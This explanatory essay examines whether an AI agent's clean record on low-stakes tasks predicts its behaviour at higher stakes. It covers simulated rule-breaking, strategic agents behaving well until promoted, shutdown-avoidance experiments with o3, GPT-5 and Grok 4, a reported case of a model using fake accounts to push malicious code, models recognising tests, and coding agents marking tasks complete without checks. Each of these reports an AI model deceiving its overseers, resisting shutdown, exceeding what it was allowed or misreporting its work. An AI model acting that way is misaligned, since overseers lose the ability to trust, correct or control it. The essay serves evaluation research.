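An agent may follow a rule only when it has little to gain by breaking it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, propose a test for this. The evaluator keeps the agent's history and the seriousness of the harm fixed, makes the task more valuable, and checks whether the agent breaks the rule more often. For example, an assistant that must never share a certain document could receive increasingly urgent requests for it.

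They tried the test on simulated learners that choose between completing a task and following a rule. Two numbers describe each situation, the value of the task and the seriousness of breaking the rule. Simulated human judges sometimes reward completing the task and sometimes following the rule, but above a certain level of seriousness they never reward completing the task. During 20,000 rounds of training, task values went no higher than 3. The researchers then set the seriousness at 2.5, where breaking the rule is always wrong, and raised the value of the task to 6.

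| How the learner decides | Violations at values seen in training | Violations at a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts past rewards in the same situation | about 0.7% | 50% |
| Weighs the task against the harm | 1% at a value of 1, then rising | 99.9% |
| Averages past rewards from similar situations | under 0.4% | 12% |
| Neural network that predicts which action the judges will reward | low | 9% |
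| Neural network that repeats its own rewarded actions | none | 69% |

The learner that weighs the task's value against the harm will break any rule if the task is valuable enough. With the weights that best fit the judges' decisions, it breaks this rule 0.5% of the time at a task value of 1, 4% at 2 and 29% at 3. An evaluator could predict this danger from tests at ordinary task values.

The network in the last row is more worrying, because it never broke the rule at any value used in its training. A record limited to those values would make it look at least as safe as the network that predicts the judges' decisions, which broke the rule only 9% of the time at a value of 6. The figures for both networks are for versions that kept training on their whole history. A version of the less safe network that trained only on its latest experience broke the rule 83% of the time.

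Giving the learner information about where the rule applies didn't help either. Brennan and colleagues gave one predicting network an extra input that marked the situations in which the judges never reward the task. At a value of 6, the network broke the rule 43% of the time with this input and 8% of the time without it.

Later training can also weaken good behaviour. The researchers modelled a learner that counts past rewards. Suppose it has met a situation 1,000 times and the judges have always rewarded it for following the rule. If it then moves to an environment that rewards only finished tasks, it needs another 1,000 encounters before it breaks the rule half the time, but it will probably have broken it at least once after 37. Predicting networks without stored history changed much faster, breaking the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters per situation. This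 is another reason to start a new record for an agent after retraining.

This study is entirely simulated, and its learners are far simpler than a language-model agent. For example, they can't ask for clarification or refer the decision to a person. Brennan and colleagues have described how to run the test on a language model but haven't yet done so. The simulations don't measure how often real agents would break a rule for a large enough reward, but they show that an agent with a perfect record at ordinary values might still do so.

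### Why answers are weak evidence about actions

Many safety tests describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would act. Anyone who relies on them has to assume that the model will behave the same way once it has tools and memory, and that its behaviour in the situations described will carry over to those it encounters in use.

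They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire might explain that the model could secretly copy itself to avoid this, and ask whether it would. At work, an agent would see office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy, a folder of files and an email that mentions the new version. It would have to notice what the email meant for it, without being offered a choice between two answers. It could also use its tools to act over many steps, and each result would affect what it did next.

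This criticism also applies to the study of risk choices, since the models only answered questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the size of the gap is still unknown. A questionnaire can still find problems with little effort. If a model answers that it would copy itself, that deserves further investigation. The opposite answer is little evidence of what the model would do with access to the files.

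They argue that training has the same weakness as testing. For example, in an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, models behaved well in chat-like tests after safety training but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. A company that had tested them only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Even if the results are taken only as evidence of how a model answers questions, they may not hold for its next version. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 27 models a set of dilemmas, some of which set respect for a person's own choice against another value, such as safety. The oldest Grok model in the study put the person's choice first in 31% of its low-stakes answers and in none of its 41 high-stakes ones. The newest did so in 33% of its low-stakes answers and 41% of its high-stakes ones.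 Comparing only the low-stakes answers would have missed the large change in the high-stakes ones.

### Predicting the next level

Good evidence of transfer would come from measuring an agent at several levels of stakes and using the results to predict its behaviour at the next level before testing it there. Suppose a support agent must check each order before issuing a refund. In large simulated tests, it skips the check 0.5% of the time for refunds of $20, 1% for $40 and 2% for $80. The rate doubles each time the amount does, so the company writes down a prediction of 4% for $160.

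The company then runs 500 tests at $160. If the prediction is right, the agent should skip about 20 checks, and the number should usually fall between 12 and 29. If it skips 60, the lower levels were a poor guide and the company shouldn't use them to justify a higher limit. If it skips 20, the company has some reason to trust the same pattern at $320, where it predicts a failure rate of 8%. That may well be too high, in which case the company has learned, without making a bad payment, not to raise the limit.

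If an agent never skips a check, the company has no trend from which to predict how it will behave when the stakes are higher. The company should then run simulated tests with amounts well above the highest the agent will handle, and offer it larger rewards for skipping the check. In Brennan and colleagues' simulation, the network that had never broken the rule did so when the highest task value was doubled.

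The tests also need to cover the kind of work the agent will do, as the pension-fund choice showed. A company that wants an agent to handle savings should test it on realistic savings decisions involving different amounts of money, with the same tools the agent will have at work.

Good behaviour in simulated tests may not carry over to real tasks, because an agent may recognise a test and behave well on purpose. A refund lottery can help the company detect this by letting it compare how often the agent skips the check on real refunds and on simulated refunds of the same size. If the agent skips the check clearly more often on real refunds, the company can't rely on its simulated results for larger amounts either.

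## When an agent may behave well in order to be promoted

An agent that wants access to larger payments has a good reason to handle small refunds correctly, whether they are real or simulated. A company that compares the two will therefore see the same record it would see from an agent that is simply reliable. This doesn't require malice or consciousness. Training may have left the agent with an aim its operators wouldn't approve of, and the agent may be able to work out that good behaviour leads to wider permissions.

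An agent that behaves well in order to be promoted is dangerous if its first bad act can't be undone. It poses little danger in Christiano's low-stakes setting, because the operators see the first bad act and can retrain the agent before it does serious harm.

### An informant who may be an enemy

Economists analysed this kind of behaviour long before AI agents existed. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In Sobel's model, an informant is either a friend, who wants the listener to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Both would claim to be friends, so the informant can show reliability only through actions. Accurate reports build a reputation, and Sobel describes when the informant benefits from exploiting it.

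A simple two-round version shows why the stakes matter. In each round, the informant reports which of two equally likely things is true. The listener chooses a number r for how much to believe the report, where 1 means trusting it completely and 0.5 means ignoring it. If the round's stakes are s, the listener loses s(1 − r)² when the report is true and sr² when it is false. The listener does best by setting r to the probability that the report is true. The enemy gains whatever the listener loses. After each round, the listener finds out whether the report was true.

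Suppose the listener is 90% sure that the informant is a friend. The stakes are 1 in the first round and S in the second. An enemy lies in the second round because it no longer needs to protect its reputation. If the listener is still 90% sure, r is 0.9 and the enemy gains 0.81S. If the listener has already caught the enemy lying, the listener ignores the report, and the enemy gains only 0.25S.

In the first round, a listener who expects the truth from both friends and enemies will set r at 1. The enemy then gains 1 immediately and 0.25S later if it lies, or nothing immediately and 0.81S later if it tells the truth. Telling the truth is therefore better for the enemy if 0.56S is more than 1, so the second round must matter at least 1.8 times as much as the first.

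Above that ratio, friends and enemies both tell the truth in the first round, so the listener learns nothing from a true report and is still 90% sure. If the second round matters less than about 1.07 times as much as the first, an enemy lies in the first round, so a true report proves that the informant is a friend. Between these ratios, an enemy lies some of the time, so a true report is only partial evidence that the informant is a friend.

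So we learn least about an agent's motives from a test when much more is at stake afterwards. A company that tries out an agent on $20 refunds before giving it access to $5,000 payments raises the stakes 250-fold. Waiting is also more attractive when the agent is already trusted. If the listener started out only 60% sure of the agent, the second round would have to matter about nine times as much as the first before an enemy would always wait.

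This enemy loses something whenever it is honest, because every true report helps someone it wants to harm. An AI agent with a hidden aim may lose nothing by answering emails well, so a smaller reward could be enough to make it wait before acting on that aim.

Sobel's theory also explains how people can work together for years without a binding contract, since even an enemy gives good service as long as its reputation is worth more to it than a betrayal. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a small amount of uncertainty about what the players want can make reputation matter, even in a game with a fixed last round.

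### What a thousand clean tasks rule out

Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new agent is reliable and never fails, a 10% chance that it is careless and fails on 1% of tasks, and a 10% chance that it is strategic. A strategic agent does every low-stakes task properly and misbehaves on the first high-stakes one. The agent then completes 1,000 low-stakes tasks without failing.

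A careless agent would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of such a record, so the operator can practically rule it out. A reliable agent and a strategic one were both certain to produce this record, so the odds between them remain 8 to 1 in favor of the reliable one. The probability that the agent is reliable rises from 80% to 89%, and the probability that it is strategic from 10% to 11%. Another million clean tasks would not change either figure.

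Before the trial, the chance of failure on the first high-stakes task was 10.1%, assuming a careless agent also fails on 1% of high-stakes tasks. After a clean trial, it is 11.1%. The estimated risk of promotion rose slightly because the clean record ruled out careless agents, most of which would have done the high-stakes task properly.

The record becomes informative if a strategic agent doesn't always manage to behave well. It might slip now and then, or be unable to tell which tasks matter. The table shows how these assumptions change the result:

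| Assumption about a strategic agent | Chance that the agent is strategic after 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|
| Never misbehaves on low-stakes tasks | 11.1% |
| Slips once in 10,000 tasks | 10.2% |
| Slips once in 1,000 tasks | 4.4% |
| Mistakes ten of the tasks for important ones, and misbehaves on each with a 20% chance | 1.3% |

In the last row, ten tasks provide more evidence than the other 990. If a strategic agent couldn't tell at all which tasks were important, it would have to either misbehave as often in harmless cases as in serious ones or always behave well, which is all the operator wants.

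The middle rows hold only if reliable agents never fail. If reliable agents also failed once in 1,000 tasks, a strategic agent that slipped equally often would look just like them, and the figure would go back to 11%. Slips help identify strategic agents only if they are more common in those agents or look different from honest mistakes.

Current models misbehave in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond what the test allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. An agent carefully building a reputation would presumably have avoided this, so the incident looks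 more like recklessness than a patient effort to earn trust.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, and so could the models' awareness that they were being tested. The clean runs are evidence about real work if training is the reason, but they correspond to the first row of the table if awareness is. Running more of the same tests can't settle the question, because we would expect the models to pass under either explanation.

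### Getting it right without a trial run

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this problem for AI systems that could escape human control, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). People can train and test a system only on inputs where bad behaviour would be safe, but they need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it could cause a catastrophe if it chose to. Testing it on dangerous inputs could cause the catastrophe they want to prevent, and they couldn't try again afterwards. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

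He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in general. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon without a full rehearsal. The system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will meet, not on every possible one.

AI is a harder case than Bob for several reasons. Even in a safe test, people may be unable to judge whether the system behaved well, for example because its work is too complicated to follow. If they reward cheating they haven't noticed, they may teach it to cheat. Some situations don't exist yet, so nobody can test how a system would behave if someone had just cured cancer, for example. The system may also be trying to defeat the test, and its internal processes are hard to understand. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable. A system with strong hacking skills,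 for instance, may be dangerous on any ordinary network.

Carlsmith proposes four steps:

1. Make sure that the system follows instructions on safe inputs.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking good behaviour in order to mislead the people testing it.
3. Make sure that it still follows instructions when the inputs become dangerous.
4. Give it instructions that rule out catastrophic behaviour.

An ordinary track record helps mainly with step 1. Step 2 requires telling reliable agents from strategic ones, which the 1,000 clean tasks couldn't do. If step 2 succeeds, step 3 becomes an ordinary scientific problem about transfer. The system may still fail in a new situation, but it isn't trying to hide how, so people can study similar changes in safe settings. Carlsmith expects step 4 to be fairly easy, because sabotage or an attempt to seize power would clearly violate most reasonable instructions.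 He admits the first three steps need significant scientific progress and hopes AI systems will help with it.

He puts considerable hope in large-scale testing. Researchers can run an AI system through a huge range of safe situations, at computer speed, and see how each change in its training affects its behaviour, which is more thorough than any study of a person could be. This testing would help greatly with an agent that sometimes slips, because each new kind of situation gives it another chance to slip. If an agent never slips, testing would help only by showing which training methods tend to produce such agents.

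Carlsmith also points out that each move to a new set of dangerous inputs is a separate attempt, though success on the first is meaningful evidence that the next will succeed. The strength of that evidence depends on what opportunities come later, because in Sobel's model an enemy who expects a still larger opportunity also behaves well at the first large one.

### How likely is a strategic agent in the first place?

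Since a clean record can't reduce the 10% in the example, it matters whether 10% was reasonable. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions the arguments for expecting such agents. His subject is whether people could shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe, so he doesn't directly answer Carlsmith's argument. But a system that resists shutdown and one that waits for a promotion would both be protecting a hidden aim from the people in charge.

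A common argument is that staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so almost any agent will resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent can have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and these may count against resisting. A catastrophe would also interfere with many of its goals. Concluding that the agent would resist anyway requires a strong assumption that the original argument doesn't include, either that the agent cares little about human welfare or that something else outweighs it.

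He also gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat it, but his preference can change once someone asks him to let go. If training can give an AI agent preferences like this, the agent may stop when asked, even when it would otherwise gain by continuing.

Thorstad thinks experiments on shutdown don't settle the matter. In the most comprehensive one, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that the instruction to accept shutdown took priority over all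 others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

Thorstad concludes that the models were mostly trying to finish their task under unclear instructions. He adds that nothing in the experiment would have done significant harm, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. These are fair criticisms of the alarming results, but the reassuring results come from the same kind of harmless task. A model that accepts shutdown during a maths test may not accept it when much more is at stake.

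Thorstad and Carlsmith could agree that behaviour in harmless tests doesn't show what an agent would do in a dangerous situation. They disagree about what to assume until there is better evidence. Thorstad wants evidence from people who predict that agents will misbehave in dangerous situations, while Carlsmith wants it from people who are relying on agents to behave. In the example, someone persuaded by Thorstad might start with a 0.1% chance that the agent is strategic instead of 10%, and the figure would still be about 0.1% after the clean record.

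If a strategic agent would certainly misbehave once promoted, an operator who believes the 11% figure should promote the agent only if the harm from misbehavior would be less than 8 times the benefit from a well-behaved agent. At 0.1%, the limit is about 1,000 times.

Thorstad's demand is reasonable for people who predict that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, because they should be able to support each step of their argument. But an operator deciding whether to hand over an irreversible task has reason to ask first for positive evidence that the agent is safe, because a gap in the argument that it is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. Measured failures of transfer are another reason to ask. The student agent, for example, learned new kinds of office work but not the safe way to do them.

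### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies already have to make this kind of judgement about their own models, which they use internally for work such as writing software and generating training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers don't want.) Anthropic raised the rating from February's "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

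The case closest to a strategic agent is severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, for four reasons:

- Its experience with earlier models suggests it is unlikely.
- So does its assessment of the current models' alignment.
- Experiments in which it deliberately designed training processes to produce bad models suggest it is somewhat unlikely.
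- The training processes it actually used are somewhat unlikely to have caused it.

The combined weight of these reasons depends on whether a single mistake could undermine them all. Suppose the odds start at 8 to 1 in favour of a reliable agent, and each of the four reasons is four times as likely to hold for a reliable model as for a strategic one. If the reasons are independent, the odds rise to 2,048 to 1. If a single mistake would undermine them all, they count for no more than one reason and the odds rise only to 32 to 1, which leaves a 3% chance that the model is strategic. A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the evidence from both the current assessment and experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

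METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

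Limited capability is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Suppose there is an 11% chance that a model is strategic, but it would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it tried. The risk is then about 0.1%. If its successor has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 5.5%, even if the successor behaves just as well in every test. The argument assumes that the model isn't hiding what it can do, and Anthropic argues separately in the report that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely.

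This reassurance may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that speed, a judgement based on what models can't yet do needs to be updated often.

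The October review was relatively light, with Jurkovic and colleagues working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had also asked employees questions. In one case, this helped Anthropic notice internal misunderstandings about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

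Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes in wording but didn't alter the conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This addresses the review's narrow basis, though wider access doesn't by itself strengthen the evidence about alignment.

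Outsiders still have to take some of it on trust. In November the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about redactions in METR's separate report on AI research at Anthropic. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

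### Evidence from inside the model

Carlsmith is confident in Bob because he knows what Bob is like and, more generally, how people work, not because he has watched Bob turn down opportunities for murder. Researchers may be able to gain similar knowledge of an AI model more directly, because they can record all its internal activity while it works. If they could tell from this activity what the model was aiming at, even a low-stakes task would provide evidence about how it would behave on high-stakes ones.

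Suppose a detector reads an agent's internal activity and flags 80% of strategic agents, but also 5% of reliable ones. The operator applies it to the agent with 1,000 clean tasks, which has an 11% chance of being strategic. If the detector doesn't flag the agent, that chance falls to 2.6%, lower than any number of clean tasks could bring it. If the detector does flag it, the chance rises to 67%.

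Repeating the reading might not help, because if the detector misses an agent due to how that agent represents its plans, it will probably miss it every time. Getting the chance down to 0.1% would take a much better detector, one that missed no more than about 1 in 130 strategic agents. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would mean testing the detector on nearly 400 agents known to be strategic and having it catch every one.

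Researchers don't have naturally strategic agents to test the detector on. They can train models to have hidden aims, but such models may differ internally from one that developed its aims by accident. Relying on the detector therefore means assuming that its accuracy transfers from trained models to accidental ones, instead of assuming that the agent's good behavior transfers to risky tasks. If the detector caught 80% of the deliberately trained models but only 20% of the accidental kind, a negative result would reduce the chance that an agent is strategic from 11% to only 9.5%.

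In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, so the team was turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

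Carlsmith thinks there may also be deeper obstacles. Very capable systems might use concepts that people can't understand, and some of what a neural network does may have no shorter explanation. He considers two alternatives. One is to build agents from parts whose interactions people can follow, even if each part remains opaque. The other is to replace today's methods with a kind of AI that is easier to understand.

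Even imperfect tools could help with narrower questions, such as whether the newer models in the cybersecurity tests recognised that they were being tested. If a tool that had reliably detected such recognition in other models found no sign of it in these models' internal activity, better training would become the more likely explanation. If the tool did find signs of recognition, researchers would still need to find out whether the models would have behaved differently without it, since a reliable agent can also notice that it is being tested.

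## Promotion rules for prescribing and office agents

Whatever an operator believes about an agent's motives, it eventually needs a rule for granting permissions based on the agent's results. Utah has such a rule for prescriptions. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began a pilot there in which its AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. State and federal laws don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

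The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients prove who they are and photograph the old label or bottle. The AI checks pharmacy records, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* described a rule in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acts alone in that class. The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has a weaker rule that counts the first 250 patients across all drugs. Doctors check every renewal for those patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after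 the fact. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The pilot's agreement excludes controlled substances, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. About 190 common drugs remain eligible.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises only that the AI will have to show consistent safety before moving on. Utah's second prescribing pilot, with a company called Legion, covers only psychiatric drugs and does set minimum scores. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next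 1,000.

### What 250 reviews can show

If the AI handled all 250 patients correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the mix of drugs those patients happened to take. With about 190 drugs on the list, there would be little more than one patient per drug on average. If five patients took a blood thinner and the AI handled all five renewals correctly, its failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level. The rule that JD Supra described would have lowered the bound for each class to 1.2%, but it would have required 2,250 reviews to cover the roughly nine classes on the list.

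In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

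That second look could only raise the figure, because it covered only renewals the first doctor had questioned. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since started an independent review. But the second doctors sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputes, which suggests doctors often disagree with each other. Even a good doctor may therefore be unable to reach a pass mark of 98%. A fairer test would have two doctors judge the same cases separately, then compare how often the AI agrees with them to how often they agree with each other.

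About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated no disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase.

Some harms don't show up in these figures, because the doctor judges each case from the information the AI collected. The state's memorandum lists facts that a full health record may contain and a pharmacy record may not, such as a recent kidney test, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. If a patient doesn't mention such a fact, the AI and the doctor make the same mistake, and Doctronic counts the case as agreement. This could happen to 5 of the 250 patients, and agreement would still be 100%.

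Other harms take too long to appear. When the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension, it warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) added that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, and that doctors may come to trust the AI's recommendations too much.

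The state replied that ordinary renewals often involve no more information. Most states let pharmacists give some refills from the dispensing history alone, and busy clinics approve requests from a queue. Patients who run out of medicine also come to harm. The comparison with ordinary renewals is fair, though the memorandum concedes that a patient's history matters most for long-term conditions. It recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, without requiring either. The state would learn more by having independent doctors examine a random sample of patients, using their full records. If the doctors examined 100 patients and found no missed problem, the rate of such problems would probably be below 3%.

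Getting 250 renewals right also does not show whether the system can handle the excluded drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injected diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe, but a record of renewing tablets would be weak evidence that it could renew injected drugs safely. The state has also had doubts about drugs already on the list. In a May memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring screening questions, regular doctor's visits and current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. Yet the same memorandum describes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as already excluded.

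The last phase would be poor at catching rare mistakes. If the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions in a month and two are dangerous, a 5% sample has only about a 10% chance of including either one.

### A promotion formula for each skill

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for office agents that learn from a particular professional. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so it might send routine reminders on its own while a person still approves every contract it drafts.

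| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe only | Guides what the agent infers |
| L0 | Write drafts that go nowhere | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Prepare work for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| L2 | Act alone | Steps in for exceptions |

Moving from Pre-L0 to L0 takes only a person's permission after a period of observation. Every later promotion follows this formula:

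Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⇔ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

The agent moves from level i to the next if and only if (⇔) all the conditions joined by "and" (∧) hold. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The conditions use the correction rate, ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x). W is a batch of consecutive outputs for one skill, |W| is the number of outputs in it, and c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct output x and 0 otherwise.

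- C1 requires improvement: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), where Wₜ is the latest batch and k is 3, so the comparison is with the batch three earlier.
- C2 requires a low rate: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, where τ_corr is the company's limit.
- SCORER is true if the company has a validated program that gives each output a quality score, Q(x). Q1 then requires at least a share p of the latest batch to score τ or more.
- H_auth is 1 if a person has explicitly authorized the promotion, and 0 otherwise.

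Suppose a company has no scorer and uses batches of 100 outputs with a limit of 2%. An agent that needs 6, 4, 3 and then 1 correction in successive batches meets C1 and C2, so a manager can promote it.

Under C1, the formula would never promote an agent that never needs correcting, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent that steadily needs corrections 1% of the time would meet C1 by chance in only about 35% of checks. The condition also favours an agent that starts badly over one that is good from the start. Requiring that the correction rate not rise significantly would serve the same purpose without these problems.

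A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. To detect this, Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time. If a reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and corrects 1% of the agent's outputs, the agent's real error rate is probably nearer 1.7%.

The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a set limit, ρ_demote, or when a measure of how unfamiliar the work is exceeds another, u_max. To regain its level, the agent must meet the whole formula again and receive a new authorization. But at L2 a person looks only at exceptions, so most errors go uncorrected and the measured rate falls simply because there is less checking. If staff read 5% of the outputs and the system counts the rest as correct, a true error rate of 10% appears as 0.5%. The system should calculate the rate only from a random sample of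 L2 work that staff review.

Nobody has tested whether the formula promotes the right agents. Weber and Taneja ran a small trial, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, but it involved no promotions or demotions. One language model wrote answers and another scored them on six qualities. Preparing the system with a professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. A change of topic lowered the average to 0.930, and switching technique restored it.

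### Evidence gates and certificates

A count of clean tasks is reliable only if someone checks that each task was clean. Khan and Kumar (2026, *Soei*) examined 45 sessions in which one developer worked with coding agents. The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code, but in 186 of these cases (58%) no test or other check took place between the edit and the agent's claim. The code may still have worked, but the record contained no evidence that it did. If a company counted 300 "completed" tasks from such an agent and only 42% had been checked, the count of checked tasks would be about 127, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3% instead of 1%.

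Khan and Kumar propose five levels, from an agent that only suggests code to one that merges and releases it unattended. Each level has an evidence gate, a minimum standard of proof for one class of task. The gate for running several agents that build on each other's work, for example, would require independent verification of at least 95% of completed tasks, compared with 42% in their data. An agent would lose its level automatically if an update or new results pushed a measure past its limit. The gates are still proposals, and the prototype detects only whether a check ran, so it would count a failed test as proof. Khan and Kumar list fixing this among their first priorities.

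*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the fourth level, the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the fifth, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every step.

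"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, issue an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level at which an agent may work. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays within that level, and the evaluator would run its own private tests. The certificate would help a company check that an agent asks for approval when it should. It wouldn't show that the agent makes good decisions when it acts alone, so it can't replace a record of results.

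### Three hundred clean tasks

None of these proposals includes a calculation of how often its rule would promote the wrong agent. Suppose, for example, that a company promotes any agent that completes 300 independent tasks without a failure. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would pass with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

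So the rule wrongly holds back about a quarter of the good agents. Allowing one failure in a longer trial reduces this error. With 473 tasks and at most one failure allowed, an agent that fails 1% of tasks still passes the trial 5% of the time, but an agent that fails 0.1% of tasks passes 92% of the time.

The chance that a promoted agent is bad depends on the mix of candidates, so it is not the same as the 5%. If half the candidates fail 1% of the time and half fail 0.1%, about 6% of those promoted by the 300-task rule are the worse kind. If nine in ten candidates are the worse kind, 37% of those promoted are too. The rule also always promotes an agent that behaves well only until promotion.

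### Checking after every task

Most managers watch the results and promote the agent when it seems ready, rather than running one trial of fixed length. Suppose the company restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent as soon as it completes 300 clean tasks in a row. The agent that fails 1% of its tasks now has about an 80% chance of promotion within 3,000 tasks. It will eventually complete such a run, on average after about 1,940 tasks, so the rule no longer excludes any agent.

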